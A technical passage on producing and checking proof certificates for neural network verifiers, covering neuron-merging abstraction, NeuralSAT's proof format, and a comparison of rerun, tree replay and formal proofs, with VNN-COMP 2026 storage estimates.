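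Merging neurons with similar ranges produces the small network. Suppose one neuron outputs between 0.2 and 0.3, another outputs between 0.25 and 0.35, and they feed into a later neuron with weights 1 and 2. Together they contribute between 0.7 and 1.0 to the later neuron's input. The small network replaces this contribution with a constant that can take any value from 0.7 to 1.0. If the property holds for all these values, it also holds for the original network.

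The method produces a proof only after a verifier has shown that the small network satisfies the property. Any verifier can do this check, even one that can't produce proofs, so a fast GPU tool could look for a suitable small network and Marabou could then produce the certificate. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller proofs but leave the implementation and evaluation to future work.

Two other 2025 papers are also theoretical. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* defines certificates that a program can check with exact fractions, and gives worked examples but no experiments. Gokavarapu proves that a contradictory system with d variables always has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of its constraints. But d counts the variables for every neuron in the network, so even this certificate could have thousands of entries. Gokavarapu's companion paper, *Incremental Certificate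 Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, combines the certificates of all leaves into one for the whole region. It also allows a verifier to merge results from several branches into a lemma that the verifier can reuse elsewhere. The paper outlines an experimental protocol but reports no results.

### Whether GPU verifiers produce proofs

NeuralSAT, which came fourth at VNN-COMP 2026, is the GPU verifier whose method seems closest to producing proofs. It combines bound propagation with the reasoning used by solvers for logic formulas. When it finds that a set of neuron signs can't lead to a counterexample, it saves this as a rule for the rest of the search. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the tool, states that this gives it a built-in mechanism for proofs and that extracting certificates would add minimal overhead. At the time, certificate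 extraction was not a finished feature.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer have since defined the activation pattern tree proof, a format that doesn't depend on the verifier and records which neurons are on or off in each branch. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that existing verifiers can generate these proofs efficiently, and that the checker uses an algorithm proven correct and clearly outperforms earlier ones. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, so it would be a natural tool to use.

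Proof output doesn't yet appear to be a standard feature of the leading GPU tools. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of all thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, and none of the descriptions mentions proof output, including those of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. A user of either tool's competition version will probably get a verdict without a certificate.

ACT, one of the entrants, has a weaker safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results stay within its computed bounds. This can expose an error but can't prove that the bounds are valid.

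The need for certificates may grow as developers use AI to write verifiers. Over two months, Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026. If Vibecheck saved certificates, users could rely on a "verified" result without reviewing all of its code.

### Rerun, replay or formal proof

| | Rerun | Tree replay | Formal proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
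| What success confirms | The verifier reaches the same verdict again | The saved leaves cover the region and every bound is positive | The saved proof rules out every counterexample |
| What users still have to trust | The whole verifier, its libraries and the GPU | The replay program and its reading of the input files | The theorem prover and the translation of the input files into equations |
| Computing cost | A full search | One bound per leaf, plus the neuron ranges | Seconds to about half an hour on average in Marabou's tests |
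| Storage | The three input files and the software | Megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | Tens to hundreds of thousands of vectors |
| Available for α,β-CROWN | Yes | Needs an export function and a replay program | Not as a documented feature |

The checking times in the formal-proof column come from Marabou's C++ checker. The column's other entries are for a checker that has itself been proved correct, such as the one in Imandra.

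Rerunning the verifier is the easiest check to arrange, and it works for every network the verifier accepts. But a rerun can fail for reasons unrelated to the property, such as timing out because the machine is busy. Once a verifier has saved a valid certificate, a timeout in a later run doesn't weaken the result.

Tree replay looks like the best fit for α,β-CROWN because it uses numbers the verifier has already computed. Someone would have to write the replay program, and its bound computation would resemble part of the verifier. If that computation used auto_LiRPA, a bug in the library could affect both the original result and the check. An independent program with outward rounding would be safer, but it would have to support every layer type in the network.

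Formal proofs require the least trust but currently use the most computing resources. They need memory, and Elboher and colleagues note that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimizations while producing proofs, which slows the search.

Both kinds of certificate prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic, but the property can still fail on the deployed system because of rounding. A replay program could allow for this by requiring each leaf's bound to exceed a proven limit on the deployed network's rounding error, rather than just zero.

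The organisers of VNN-COMP would like to require proofs for "unsat" answers, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. SobolBox, which bases its "unsat" answers on samples, could then no longer earn points for them. The organisers would also have to store and check the proofs. α,β-CROWN gave 1,982 "unsat" answers in the 2026 main track, so at 200 megabytes per proof, that tool alone would produce about 400 gigabytes.
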